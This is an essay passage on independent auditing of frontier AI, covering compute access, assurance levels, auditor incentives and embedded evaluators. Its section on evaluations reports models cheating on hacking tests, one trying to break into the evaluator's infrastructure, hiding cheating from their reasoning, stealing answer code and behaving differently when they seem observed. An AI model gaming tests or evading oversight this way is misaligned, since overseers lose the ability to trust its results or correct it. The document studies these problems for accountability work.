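The same researchers looked at three joint testing exercises that the international network of AI safety institutes ran from November 2024 to July 2025. If countries lacked control only because they were poor, the network's rich members should all have had plenty of control.

Singapore and the United Kingdom helped lead all three exercises and ran models in each. Kenya, the only African member, has no documented role in the first. In the second, Kenyan staff checked the models' answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis of them. In the third, they also wrote ten new tasks about fraud and phishing, but Singapore ran these on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides. There is no record of Kenya running a model in any of the three.

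A weakness of this division of labour was that Kenyan staff were well placed to spot grading mistakes in Kiswahili but didn't control the grading system. In the third exercise, the AI models that graded the answers disagreed with human reviewers 15% to 41% of the time, depending on the model, and generally did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

Canada has no record of running models either, so national income can't be the whole explanation. Both countries may have chosen their roles, or the reports may have left out some of their work. Having one institute run everything also makes the results easier to compare. Kenya could accept that arrangement and still gain a lot from the right to rerun its own tasks afterwards. Adan and colleagues go further and recommend that every participant get direct access to models and computing power and lead at least one part of the test.

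### Objections to public computing power

Critics of public computing power can point out that researchers can't use it to run the models that most need checking. OpenAI and Anthropic don't hand over the weights of their best models, so a researcher with a million hours on Isambard-AI still has to pay to query those models. Britain's large awards offer only computing time, so winners can't use them for API fees.

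Researchers can study open-weight models, which are not far behind closed ones. In July 2026, AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Researchers can therefore develop testing methods on fairly capable models, and check models that anybody can download. But two models with similar abilities can have very different safeguards, so researchers can't learn whether Claude's refusals are reliable by studying DeepSeek's. For research on closed models, grants for API fees would be more useful than GPU hours.

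Another objection is that companies already give researchers free credits, at no cost to taxpayers. These credits work well for a single study but less well for testing every new model over five years, because none of the company programmes that Adan and colleagues examined offers long-term access that renews automatically. Amazon's research credits run in 12-month cycles, and OpenAI decides whether to accept a new application after each project. IrokoBench, another benchmark for African languages, had to combine five short-term sources of support.

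Researchers who rely on credits, like invited evaluators, worry that they could lose the next award if they write a harsh report. None of the commercial programmes has made public its rules on what researchers may publish. There is no evidence that OpenAI influenced Uhura's results. Public funding would reduce this pressure on researchers, but a programme like NAIRR, which relies partly on company donations, doesn't remove it.

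Governments can withdraw access too. Britain reserves the right to pause a project on its public machines for "urgent national requirements", which could ruin an evaluation that has to finish before a model's release. So a researcher using Isambard-AI doesn't fully control the infrastructure by Adan and colleagues' standard. Depending on the government is still better than depending on the developer, because the government usually has less to lose from a bad result.

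I think the most serious objection is that governments use public computing power mainly to help their own AI industries. *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Britain gave Cosine, a start-up that makes coding models, 500,000 hours on Isambard-AI. That is 50 times the standard award for newcomers. The UK government's *Cloud access call* offered small and medium-sized companies up to £400,000 of commercial cloud computing per project. Some of the subsidy also goes to large companies, because governments buy chips from Nvidia and Intel and cloud credits from commercial providers.

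Subsidy rules limit this only slightly. Under the open access call, free computing time can cover at most 70% of a small company's project costs for feasibility studies and industrial research, or 45% for later development. These limits make companies contribute, but they don't reserve any computing time for people who check AI systems.

Helping start-ups is a legitimate goal, but it doesn't make anyone accountable, and it can create a conflict of interest. The British programme that supports Cosine has an option to invest in the company's next funding round. If an independent researcher wanted to test Cosine's model on Isambard-AI, the government would be deciding whether to help find flaws in the model of a company it might partly own.

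A government could avoid most of these problems by setting aside some of its computing time for evaluation and letting an independent panel award it. Five percent of Isambard-AI would be about 2.4 million GPU hours a year, enough for around 30 of the fine-tuning studies described above. The awards would need to last several years, include money for API fees and guarantee that researchers can publish their results. The government would also have to promise not to pause a test already running.

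## Audit, evaluation and certification: what an assurance firm delivers

Researchers with good access, data and computing power can produce test results, but a hospital or an insurer usually wants a conclusion it can rely on without redoing the work. Private firms sell several kinds of conclusion, which buyers can easily confuse.

### What each product covers

The narrowest product is a test of one model. A firm such as Gray Swan runs a particular version on a set of tasks and reports how often the model misbehaved. The result applies only to that version on those tasks, so a buyer can't use it to judge how the developer protects the model's weights or who can stop a release.

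An audit of a company's practices can cover such questions. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the nonprofit evaluator METR used non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risks of the AI these companies use internally. No outsider could have done this by querying the companies' public products.

Certification of an AI management system covers a company's policies, roles and procedures for handling AI risks. The standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets the requirements, and certifiers such as DNV check whether a company meets them. DNV's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* describes the result as evidence of "structured process governance". AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold certificates, according to CEPA, a policy institute. But Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* says the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". In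 principle, a company could decide that a 5% error rate is acceptable, document its reasons, assign someone to review them every year, and still conform.

Verification by an independent verification organization (IVO) is supposed to be more specific. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* promotes a model in which the government sets safety outcomes and licensed private bodies check whether a system achieves them. Kalkar and colleagues want every finding to name the version, its permitted uses, its users, the controls around it and whatever the verifier left out. The finding would not automatically apply to another customer or setting. IVO verification is still mostly a plan. California passed a framework for designating IVOs in September 2026, and Connecticut passed a pilot in May that allows up to five.

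Insurers want to know how likely a claim is and how much it might cost. The closest thing they have to a rating is probably AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also offers insurance. According to Schellman, an assessment firm that works with AIUC, certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents. AIUC does the technical tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects audit evidence. KPMG holds the certificate for its own agentic system and lists the AI companies Harvey and Cursor among the other holders. The certificate doesn't include an expected loss, so underwriters still have to estimate it.

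Many software buyers already ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines a vendor's general controls. Zeltser points out that SOC 2 doesn't cover the agent-specific risks that AIUC-1 targets. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, reports that AIUC and the AICPA, the accountants' professional body, now offer SOC 2 and AIUC-1 together.

### How Anthropic passed one check and failed another

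Anthropic (2025) announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025 and called it "independent validation" of its framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. In a February 2026 risk report, the company argued that its models posed very little catastrophic risk through automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that argument using additional non-public material and concluded in May that the report did not adequately support it.

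These findings are compatible because the certifier checked whether Anthropic had a process for assessing risks, while METR checked whether one of the resulting arguments was well supported. METR's conclusion doesn't mean that the risk was high, since a poorly supported claim can still be true. METR was more positive about another Anthropic report, on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence "generally clearly represented", but asked for more analysis in places.

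A hospital that saw only the certificate might well assume someone had checked Anthropic's risk estimates. Desai warns that customers can mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement if major risks fall outside the scope. As Schellman's chief executive, Desai has a commercial interest in higher standards for auditors, but the warning is fair.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about a whole company from one part of it. For example, an auditor might approve the flagship product and miss a riskier internal model, or test a model with different filters from the ones customers get. Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. And a company may secure its public service well but its model weights badly.

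### The four assurance levels

A buyer can't tell from the word "audit" whether the auditor spent three weeks or three years on the work. The AI assurance levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose are meant to fix this. An AAL indicates how much confidence to place in the auditor's conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

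| Level | Evidence the auditor sees | Trust in the company's word | What the auditor can conclude | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | API access to several versions for weeks or a few months, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | Takes most statements at face value | There were no glaring problems in one system | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months of partial access to models' internals, test logs, decision records and staff | Checks samples; assumes that they are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | The company ran the tests it reported and followed its own rules in the areas examined | $1 million or more |
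| AAL-3 (high) | Years of access to all models, training data, computing records and safety-related messages | Assumes that the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The claims are very likely true, and there were no large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several separate teams | Assumes the company may be trying hard to cheat | The claims hold even if the company is trying to deceive auditors | Several million dollars a year |

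Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. They thought that, with significant investment, AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but they were very unsure about both the dates and the costs.

They count METR's review of Anthropic's first sabotage report, a pilot in 2025, among the first AAL-1 audits. METR saw redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. For its later review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).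 METR had far more evidence than the public gets, but Anthropic still supplied most of it.

### One claim at two levels

Suppose a developer says that its new coding model can't reliably help anyone carry out a novel cyberattack, and that it established this before release.

At AAL-1, the auditor might have three weeks. It connects to several versions of the model through the API, switches off the safety filters, runs its own private hacking tests and spends a few days trying to trick the model into helping with attacks. It also reads the developer's summary of its own tests and asks a few key employees who reports to whom. If the model writes working attack code in standard tests, the auditor will notice. If not, the auditor can report that three weeks of API access produced no evidence that the model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. It has to rely mostly on the developer's word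 that the developer ruled out this ability before release.

At AAL-2, the auditor has several months and can read the test logs and release records. The developer reported results on 150 hacking tasks, but the logs show that it ran 200 and dropped 50 as "faulty". The auditor reruns the dropped tasks and finds that most of them work and that the model solved nine. An engineer mentions in an interview that the release meeting was held before the last tests had finished. Both parts of the claim now look doubtful, but an honest and competent AAL-1 auditor could have given the same developer a clean report.

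If the auditor finds nothing like this, it can say that it reproduced the developer's results and confirmed that the developer followed its release procedure. It can also compare statistical patterns in the outputs to confirm that the model it tested is the one customers use.

An AAL-2 auditor can still miss problems because it only checks samples. If a developer misreported 5 of its 100 internal tests and the auditor reruns 10 at random, it has about a 42% chance of picking at least one of the five. Rerunning 30 would raise the chance to about 84%. Rerunning tests also wouldn't reveal a second, more dangerous model that the developer never mentioned.

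### What a clean result supports

If a model fails each test independently with probability *p*, the chance that it passes all *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still reasonably consistent with a clean result is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. That value is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

If a model passes all 300 tests, the auditor can claim with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 1%. A single failure would raise that limit to about 1.6%. If people send the model a million similar requests a day, a failure rate just under 1% means almost 10,000 failures a day. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in a million, the auditor would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

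Even these limits are too low if the tests aren't independent. Gray Swan's cheating benchmark runs each of its 25 scenarios several times. If repeated runs of the same scenario mostly end the same way, a model with a perfect record has effectively passed closer to 25 tests than several hundred, and the limit would be about 11%.

The calculation also applies only to situations like those tested. Like the 99% refusal rate, it is a poor guide to how often an attacker who keeps rephrasing a request will succeed.

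### Cheating, test awareness and updates

Statistics can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* described tests in which a model has to find a hidden code by hacking into a simulated system, within set rules. Every model AISI checked for cheating tried to break the rules at least sometimes. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, according to The Next Web. A configuration mistake made one task impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation infrastructure, but it did no damage.

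An auditor can't solve this by asking the model whether it cheated. The models in AISI's experiments described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. AISI manually reviews transcripts to make sure that cheating hasn't inflated its published results, but an auditor with a three-week contract may not have time to do this.

A model that cheats on an evaluation can make the result almost meaningless. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of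 13 to 11,400 hours, as R&D World reports. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust.

The most cautious way to score a model that cheats on a test isn't obvious. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task. But if the auditor is testing hacking ability, breaking into the scoring system is decent evidence of that ability, and counting it as a failure could make the model look safer than it is.

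Models can also behave differently for auditors than for customers. In August 2026 Transluce reported that frontier models changed their behaviour depending on who the user appeared to be, even when the task stayed the same. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but that models gave more cautious answers to users who appeared to be AI lab employees. The reasoning of older models sometimes noted who the user appeared to be. The reasoning of newer models no longer does, so auditors have lost one of the easier ways to spot the problem.

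Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling real conversations doesn't let auditors anticipate problems. Both seem right, so an auditor could run artificial tests before release and then check the results against a sample of real use, though that check requires access to private conversations, which few outsiders have.

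A valid result can soon be out of date. Kalkar and colleagues estimate that leading labs release a new model about every two months, so an AAL-2 audit could easily finish after the next model comes out. A buyer also cannot assume that related models behave alike. In Gray Swan's cheating test, Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs, more than twice the rate of Gemini 4 Neon, whose report is dated six days later. Documents also change. Anthropic revised its Opus 4.6 sabotage report within three weeks, and METR (2026) had to review both versions.

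Brundage and colleagues would make audit conclusions expire automatically once their assumptions no longer hold. Auditors would examine slow-changing areas such as governance once or twice a year, do an extra review after a major release or incident, and use software to monitor the model's behaviour in between. AIUC-1's quarterly tests are a step in this direction, but a developer that releases a model every two months could still launch and replace one between tests.

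### Which harms should auditors look for?

Kalkar and colleagues argue that governments are building verification around catastrophic risks at a few frontier companies and neglecting everyday harms. Their survey of American laws and bills mostly supports this. Illinois's audit mandate and both federal proposals they list concern catastrophic risks from frontier models. They also criticise a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only on an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

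They object that this approach produces evidence about developers' models when most organisations need evidence about their own use of AI. An employer might use the same model to draft emails and to screen job applicants. Probably only the screening needs independent verification, and a test of the model's bioweapons knowledge won't show whether the screening is fair.

*Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) adds that people choose which risks to name and measure, and that treating risk as a technical property of models draws attention away from questions of rights and remedies. But a law can cover an everyday harm and still achieve little. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* reports that the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

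The best reply is that the gravest risks should be addressed first. A pandemic cannot be undone, whereas a court can compensate an applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejected. There are also few frontier developers, so a small number of skilled auditors could cover them all, and fixing a flaw in one of their models can protect everyone who builds on it. Similarly, Brundage and colleagues write that if risk closely tracks raw capability, the most capable systems and their developers may need particular scrutiny. Their proposal is broader than the laws that Kalkar and colleagues criticise because it also covers errors that harm users, addiction to AI and the encouragement of self-harm.

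However, tests give the weakest evidence about rare catastrophes. Three hundred tests without a failure can't show that a disaster is less likely than one in a million. Once the basic tests for catastrophic risks are done, it is probably more useful to audit the company's practices, such as how it secures its model weights and who can stop a release, than to run a few hundred more tests. Everyday harms are often common enough to measure. If a hiring tool selects 30% of applicants from one group and 24% of equally qualified applicants from another, an auditor would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with about 850 applicants from each group, which many large employers could supply.

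The two kinds of work also compete only partly for the same staff, since a bioweapons audit needs virologists, while an audit of hiring tools needs statisticians and employment lawyers. Some firms already test for both kinds of harm. Gray Swan's tracker covers four catastrophic risk areas and five general ones, and its results for Gemini 4 Hydrogen include scores of 17.0% for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users too readily) and 30.7% for dark patterns (manipulating them). Such scores are a useful start, though an employer or a school would still need to know how the model behaves with its own users.

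So the reply justifies doing the most expensive audits at frontier developers first, but not limiting verification to catastrophic risks. Kalkar and colleagues are right to worry that institutions built only for those risks would be hard to adapt later. Fathom, the main advocate of IVOs, leaves open whether they should also check for ordinary harm to people and property. Connecticut's pilot could cover such harms because the state sets the standards, while the two federal proposals would have IVOs assess only catastrophic risks.

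## Independence: who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor with excellent staff and months of access can still write a misleading report, because an honest one might lose it the next contract. Frontier developers currently choose their own auditors, and often pay them too. Almost everyone agrees that auditors should be independent, but an auditor can easily be independent in some ways and not in others.

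### The parts of independence

The choice of auditor matters even if no money changes hands. Suppose the developer in the AAL-2 example asks three evaluators how they would treat its 50 dropped hacking tests. Two would rerun them all. The third would accept a written explanation, so the developer chooses it. All three are honest, and the third might do the same for any client, but the developer has still picked its own conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement partly to stop companies from shopping for auditors this way.

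An auditor can depend on a company even if it takes no payment from it. METR is funded mainly by donations, accepts no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier companies' employees, but it uses "significant free tokens" from developers. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR isn't financially independent because tokens are worth cash. This seems partly right. Tokens can't pay METR's staff, so they are less tempting than a fee, but METR would struggle to do its research if several developers cut off its access.

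A developer that controls the scope of an audit can make the other safeguards useless. Suppose a regulator picks the auditor at random and pays it in full, but the developer lets it examine only released models. The auditor can then write a truthful report that misses the riskiest model. Kalkar and colleagues would let auditors return a finding of "insufficient evidence", so that a company can't pass by withholding information.

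An auditor's right to publish is less useful if the developer can remove the evidence. The auditor might be free to write that a model's safeguards are inadequate, but have to cut the test results that support this. Readers then have to trust the auditor's judgment instead of the developer's, which is an improvement, but they still can't check it.

An auditor that also sells advice to the company it audits has more to lose from a harsh report. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. The consulting firm Accenture is in a somewhat similar position in AI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names Accenture as one of Anthropic's evaluators, and in December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to help large companies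 adopt Claude. Accenture's evaluators may be scrupulous, but a finding that Claude wasn't safe enough for banks would hurt their colleagues' sales.

Side businesses can also make an auditor stricter. AIUC insures AI agents as well as certifying them, so it loses money if it certifies agents that later cause expensive damage. But it can't sell many policies if few agents pass.

Social ties are the hardest conflicts of interest to regulate. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the client would usually count as conflicted. Kalkar and colleagues would exclude evaluators who hold equity in the company, or whose immediate family does, and Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off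 periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Neither rule would cover an evaluator whose former flatmate runs the team under review. A rule that did would also exclude many of the people who know how to do the work, because the field is small. The most practical answer is probably to disclose such ties and keep evaluators from reviewing teams where they have them.

### When leniency pays

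Under the usual arrangement, called auditee-pays, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. This can give the auditor a financial reason to be lenient, even if nobody takes a bribe. Suppose an audit firm earns $2 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for five more years. If an adverse finding raises the chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points, it costs the firm 0.4 × $10 million, or $4 million, in expected fees. If a lenient report has a 5% chance of being exposed and leading to a $20 million penalty, its expected cost is $1 million. The firm is therefore $3 million better off, on average, if it is lenient.

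To change this, a regulator could raise the chance of exposure above 20% or the penalty above $80 million. A higher penalty wouldn't work well for AI auditors, because most are small, and a firm that would go bankrupt at $20 million has no more reason to fear an $80 million fine than a $20 million one.

If a public body assigns auditors at random, the developer can't punish an adverse finding by hiring someone else next year. The auditor no longer stands to lose $4 million by reporting honestly, so honesty becomes the better choice by $1 million. But random assignment doesn't make auditors work hard. If the fee is fixed and a firm can save $1.5 million by skipping half the tests, it may skip them and accept the $1 million risk. So somebody also has to check the auditors' work.

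An unpaid evaluator makes a similar calculation, but it risks losing access instead of fees. In METR's early 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies had no right to approve the public report, but METR disclosed that its need for good working relationships had still affected the pilot's design and some of its judgments. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant".

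Leaving out weak claims is good practice anyway. A bigger problem is that METR let any company withdraw silently before it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew when it saw its results.

### Credit ratings before 2008

The best-known failure of having auditees pay their auditors is in credit ratings. Investors paid for bond ratings until the 1970s, when the agencies began charging the companies and banks that issued the bonds. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled risky mortgages into securities and paid agencies to rate them. If one agency refused to give the top grade, AAA, the bank could go to another, as Kalkar and colleagues recount. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 eventually lost that grade.

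The payment model can't be the whole explanation, because issuers also paid for ratings of ordinary company bonds, which proved much more reliable. The agencies' models also badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide.

Credit rating agencies had far fewer clients for mortgage securities than for corporate bonds. In a sample of subprime deals that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examined in 2008, 12 firms had arranged about 80% of them. An agency could risk annoying a manufacturer that issued a bond every few years, but not a bank that brought it new deals every month. The market for frontier AI audits looks more like the one for mortgage securities, since it has only a handful of possible clients and each would want a new audit for every major model.

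If a government helps more AI audit firms enter the market but still lets developers choose among them, audits could become more lenient. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found a similar effect among credit rating agencies. As a third agency, Fitch, gained market share from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two older agencies' ratings of company bonds became more generous and predicted defaults less well.

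### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence that better incentives can fix this problem comes from pollution audits in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit by a private firm, which the plant chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a test of a different system, run with the state's pollution regulator.

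The trial covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in the treatment group and left the other 240 under the old system. The treatment changed four things at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, which was high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
- A separate team measured the pollution again for a random sample of about a fifth of the readings.
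- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the team's.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors often made them up rather than just measuring carelessly.

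Auditors in the treatment group were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The difference remained between reports by the same auditor under both systems, so the old system's auditors evidently knew how to measure pollution. The treatment plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group, which would move a typical plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The reductions came mostly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Gujarat introduced random assignment for these audits in 2015.

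The trial's main limit is that every plant in the treatment group got all the reforms together, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without repeat measurements, or how much central payment would achieve without either. The calculation above suggests that random assignment and repeat measurements each depend on the other to work, but the trial didn't test this.

The reform would probably be harder to copy for AI audits than for pollution audits. Soot has an agreed unit and a legal limit, and a second team can measure it cheaply. Two competent AI auditors could honestly disagree on whether a model's safeguards are adequate, and repeating an AAL-2 audit would cost another $1 million or more. Bonuses for accuracy would work when auditors measure a refusal rate, but not when they judge how well a company makes decisions. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants, whereas a scheme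 for frontier AI might have ten developers and three or four qualified auditors. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant that polluted too much. Without a comparable threat, AI developers might not change their behavior even if audit reports became more honest.

### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access close to an employee's. Both had also joined a voluntary White House accord on outside evaluation. Anthropic's arrangement began in October, and OpenAI announced its own in November.

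| Evaluator | Task | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, including from AI that speeds up AI research | Six staff with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Find out whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; selected models and training records | Redactions; restrictions on what employees tell them |
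| Transluce at OpenAI | Review OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models | Redactions; nothing about internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model and records from that run | Redactions and requests for delay |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study models' internals during training | Its own analysis platform, used on OpenAI's models | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish findings |

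METR's access at Anthropic is the deepest of these. Anthropic can't block METR's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions of some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish.

METR soon used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic publicly. Anthropic had judged in its August risk report that its models had not crossed an early warning threshold for automated AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic wouldn't have published this, so Gyges's flat "no"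 to the question of whether METR is a meaningful check looks too strong.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe some of what was missing.

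Anthropic's reason is plausible, since competitors would want details of how a company speeds up its research. But the redactions also make it hard for other experts to dispute METR's conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. A financial auditor can issue a short opinion because accountants have agreed on what the opinion means, but METR itself said that its evidence, much of which was redacted, had "multiple plausible interpretations".

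OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access", but many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Few employees will report a problem under those conditions. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

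*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

The most worrying term is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. If Transluce found that such a model deceived its testers, it could not tell the public, though the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings. Outsiders have no other way to learn about these models, so embedded evaluators would be most useful to them here.

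*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a different restriction on Apollo, which can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo about a premature release meeting, as in the AAL-2 example, Apollo could look for a record of it or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If Apollo found no record and OpenAI declined to confirm, Apollo could publish only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from unverified claims, but it also gives the company some control over the most embarrassing kind of evidence. One useful protection for Apollo is that OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

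OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for delays before publication, so customers might not see a report until the model's successor has come out.

Goodfire is the hardest to call independent. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a hospital or regulator shouldn't treat its work as an audit.

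Both companies can also end these arrangements. Anthropic has compared METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Gyges objects that a bank can't remove its examiners. METR's November review shows that evaluators can publish unwelcome findings under these conditions. It is unknown whether a company would keep its evaluators after they published a seriously damaging one.

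### Remedies and their costs

Proposals to fix the problem differ mainly in who would choose the auditor. None of the main proposals includes a budget, so the cost figures here are rough estimates based on Brundage and colleagues' audit prices.

| Remedy | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory pooled fund | A committee separate from the developers | All covered developers | Perhaps $14 million a year for ten developers; a new law and a new institution |
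| Opt-in clearinghouse | A federal intermediary | Developers that join | Similar costs per audit; developers can stay out |
| Regulator-ordered review | The regulator or the company | The company under review | $1 million or more per thorough review; usually comes after something has gone wrong |
| Ban on side services | The company | The company | Little public money; auditors lose income and some may leave |

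Kalkar and colleagues propose a pooled fund. The law would require developers to pay fees in advance to a fund administrator, and neither they nor the auditors would have a say in how it is run. Auditors would bid for each job by submitting a plan. A committee would drop unqualified bidders and then choose among the rest by rotation or open competition. The company could object to an auditor only for a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications. The fund would pay auditors for completing agreed steps, with nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. It would also hold a reserve for repeat audits, which neither the company nor the original auditor could block.

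This is close to what worked in Gujarat. If ten developers each needed one AAL-2 audit a year at $1 million, and the fund repeated a fifth of the work, the audits would cost $12 million, or about $14 million with 15% added for administration. METR alone raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for frontier developers. Extending the fund to thousands of companies that only use AI would cost much more.

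Politics is a bigger obstacle. After the financial crisis, Congress told the SEC to study a system in which a board would assign credit rating agencies to securities. The SEC did the study but never set up the system.

Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits, with money from an opt-in industry fee. Developers would probably resist this less than a compulsory charge. But a developer that expects a bad result could decline to join, so the scheme would need to offer members something valuable. Garcia and Siegel Singh also argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence, so they want private auditors to do the audits. A clearinghouse under direct government oversight might be open to the same influence,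 though it would not write the audit reports.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can already require a bank to pay for a review by a "skilled person". The regulator can appoint the reviewer or let the bank do it, but only appointment by the regulator removes the reviewer's incentive to be lenient. These reviews suit cases like the Hugging Face break-in, where a regulator knows roughly what to look for, but they are less useful for finding problems that nobody suspects.

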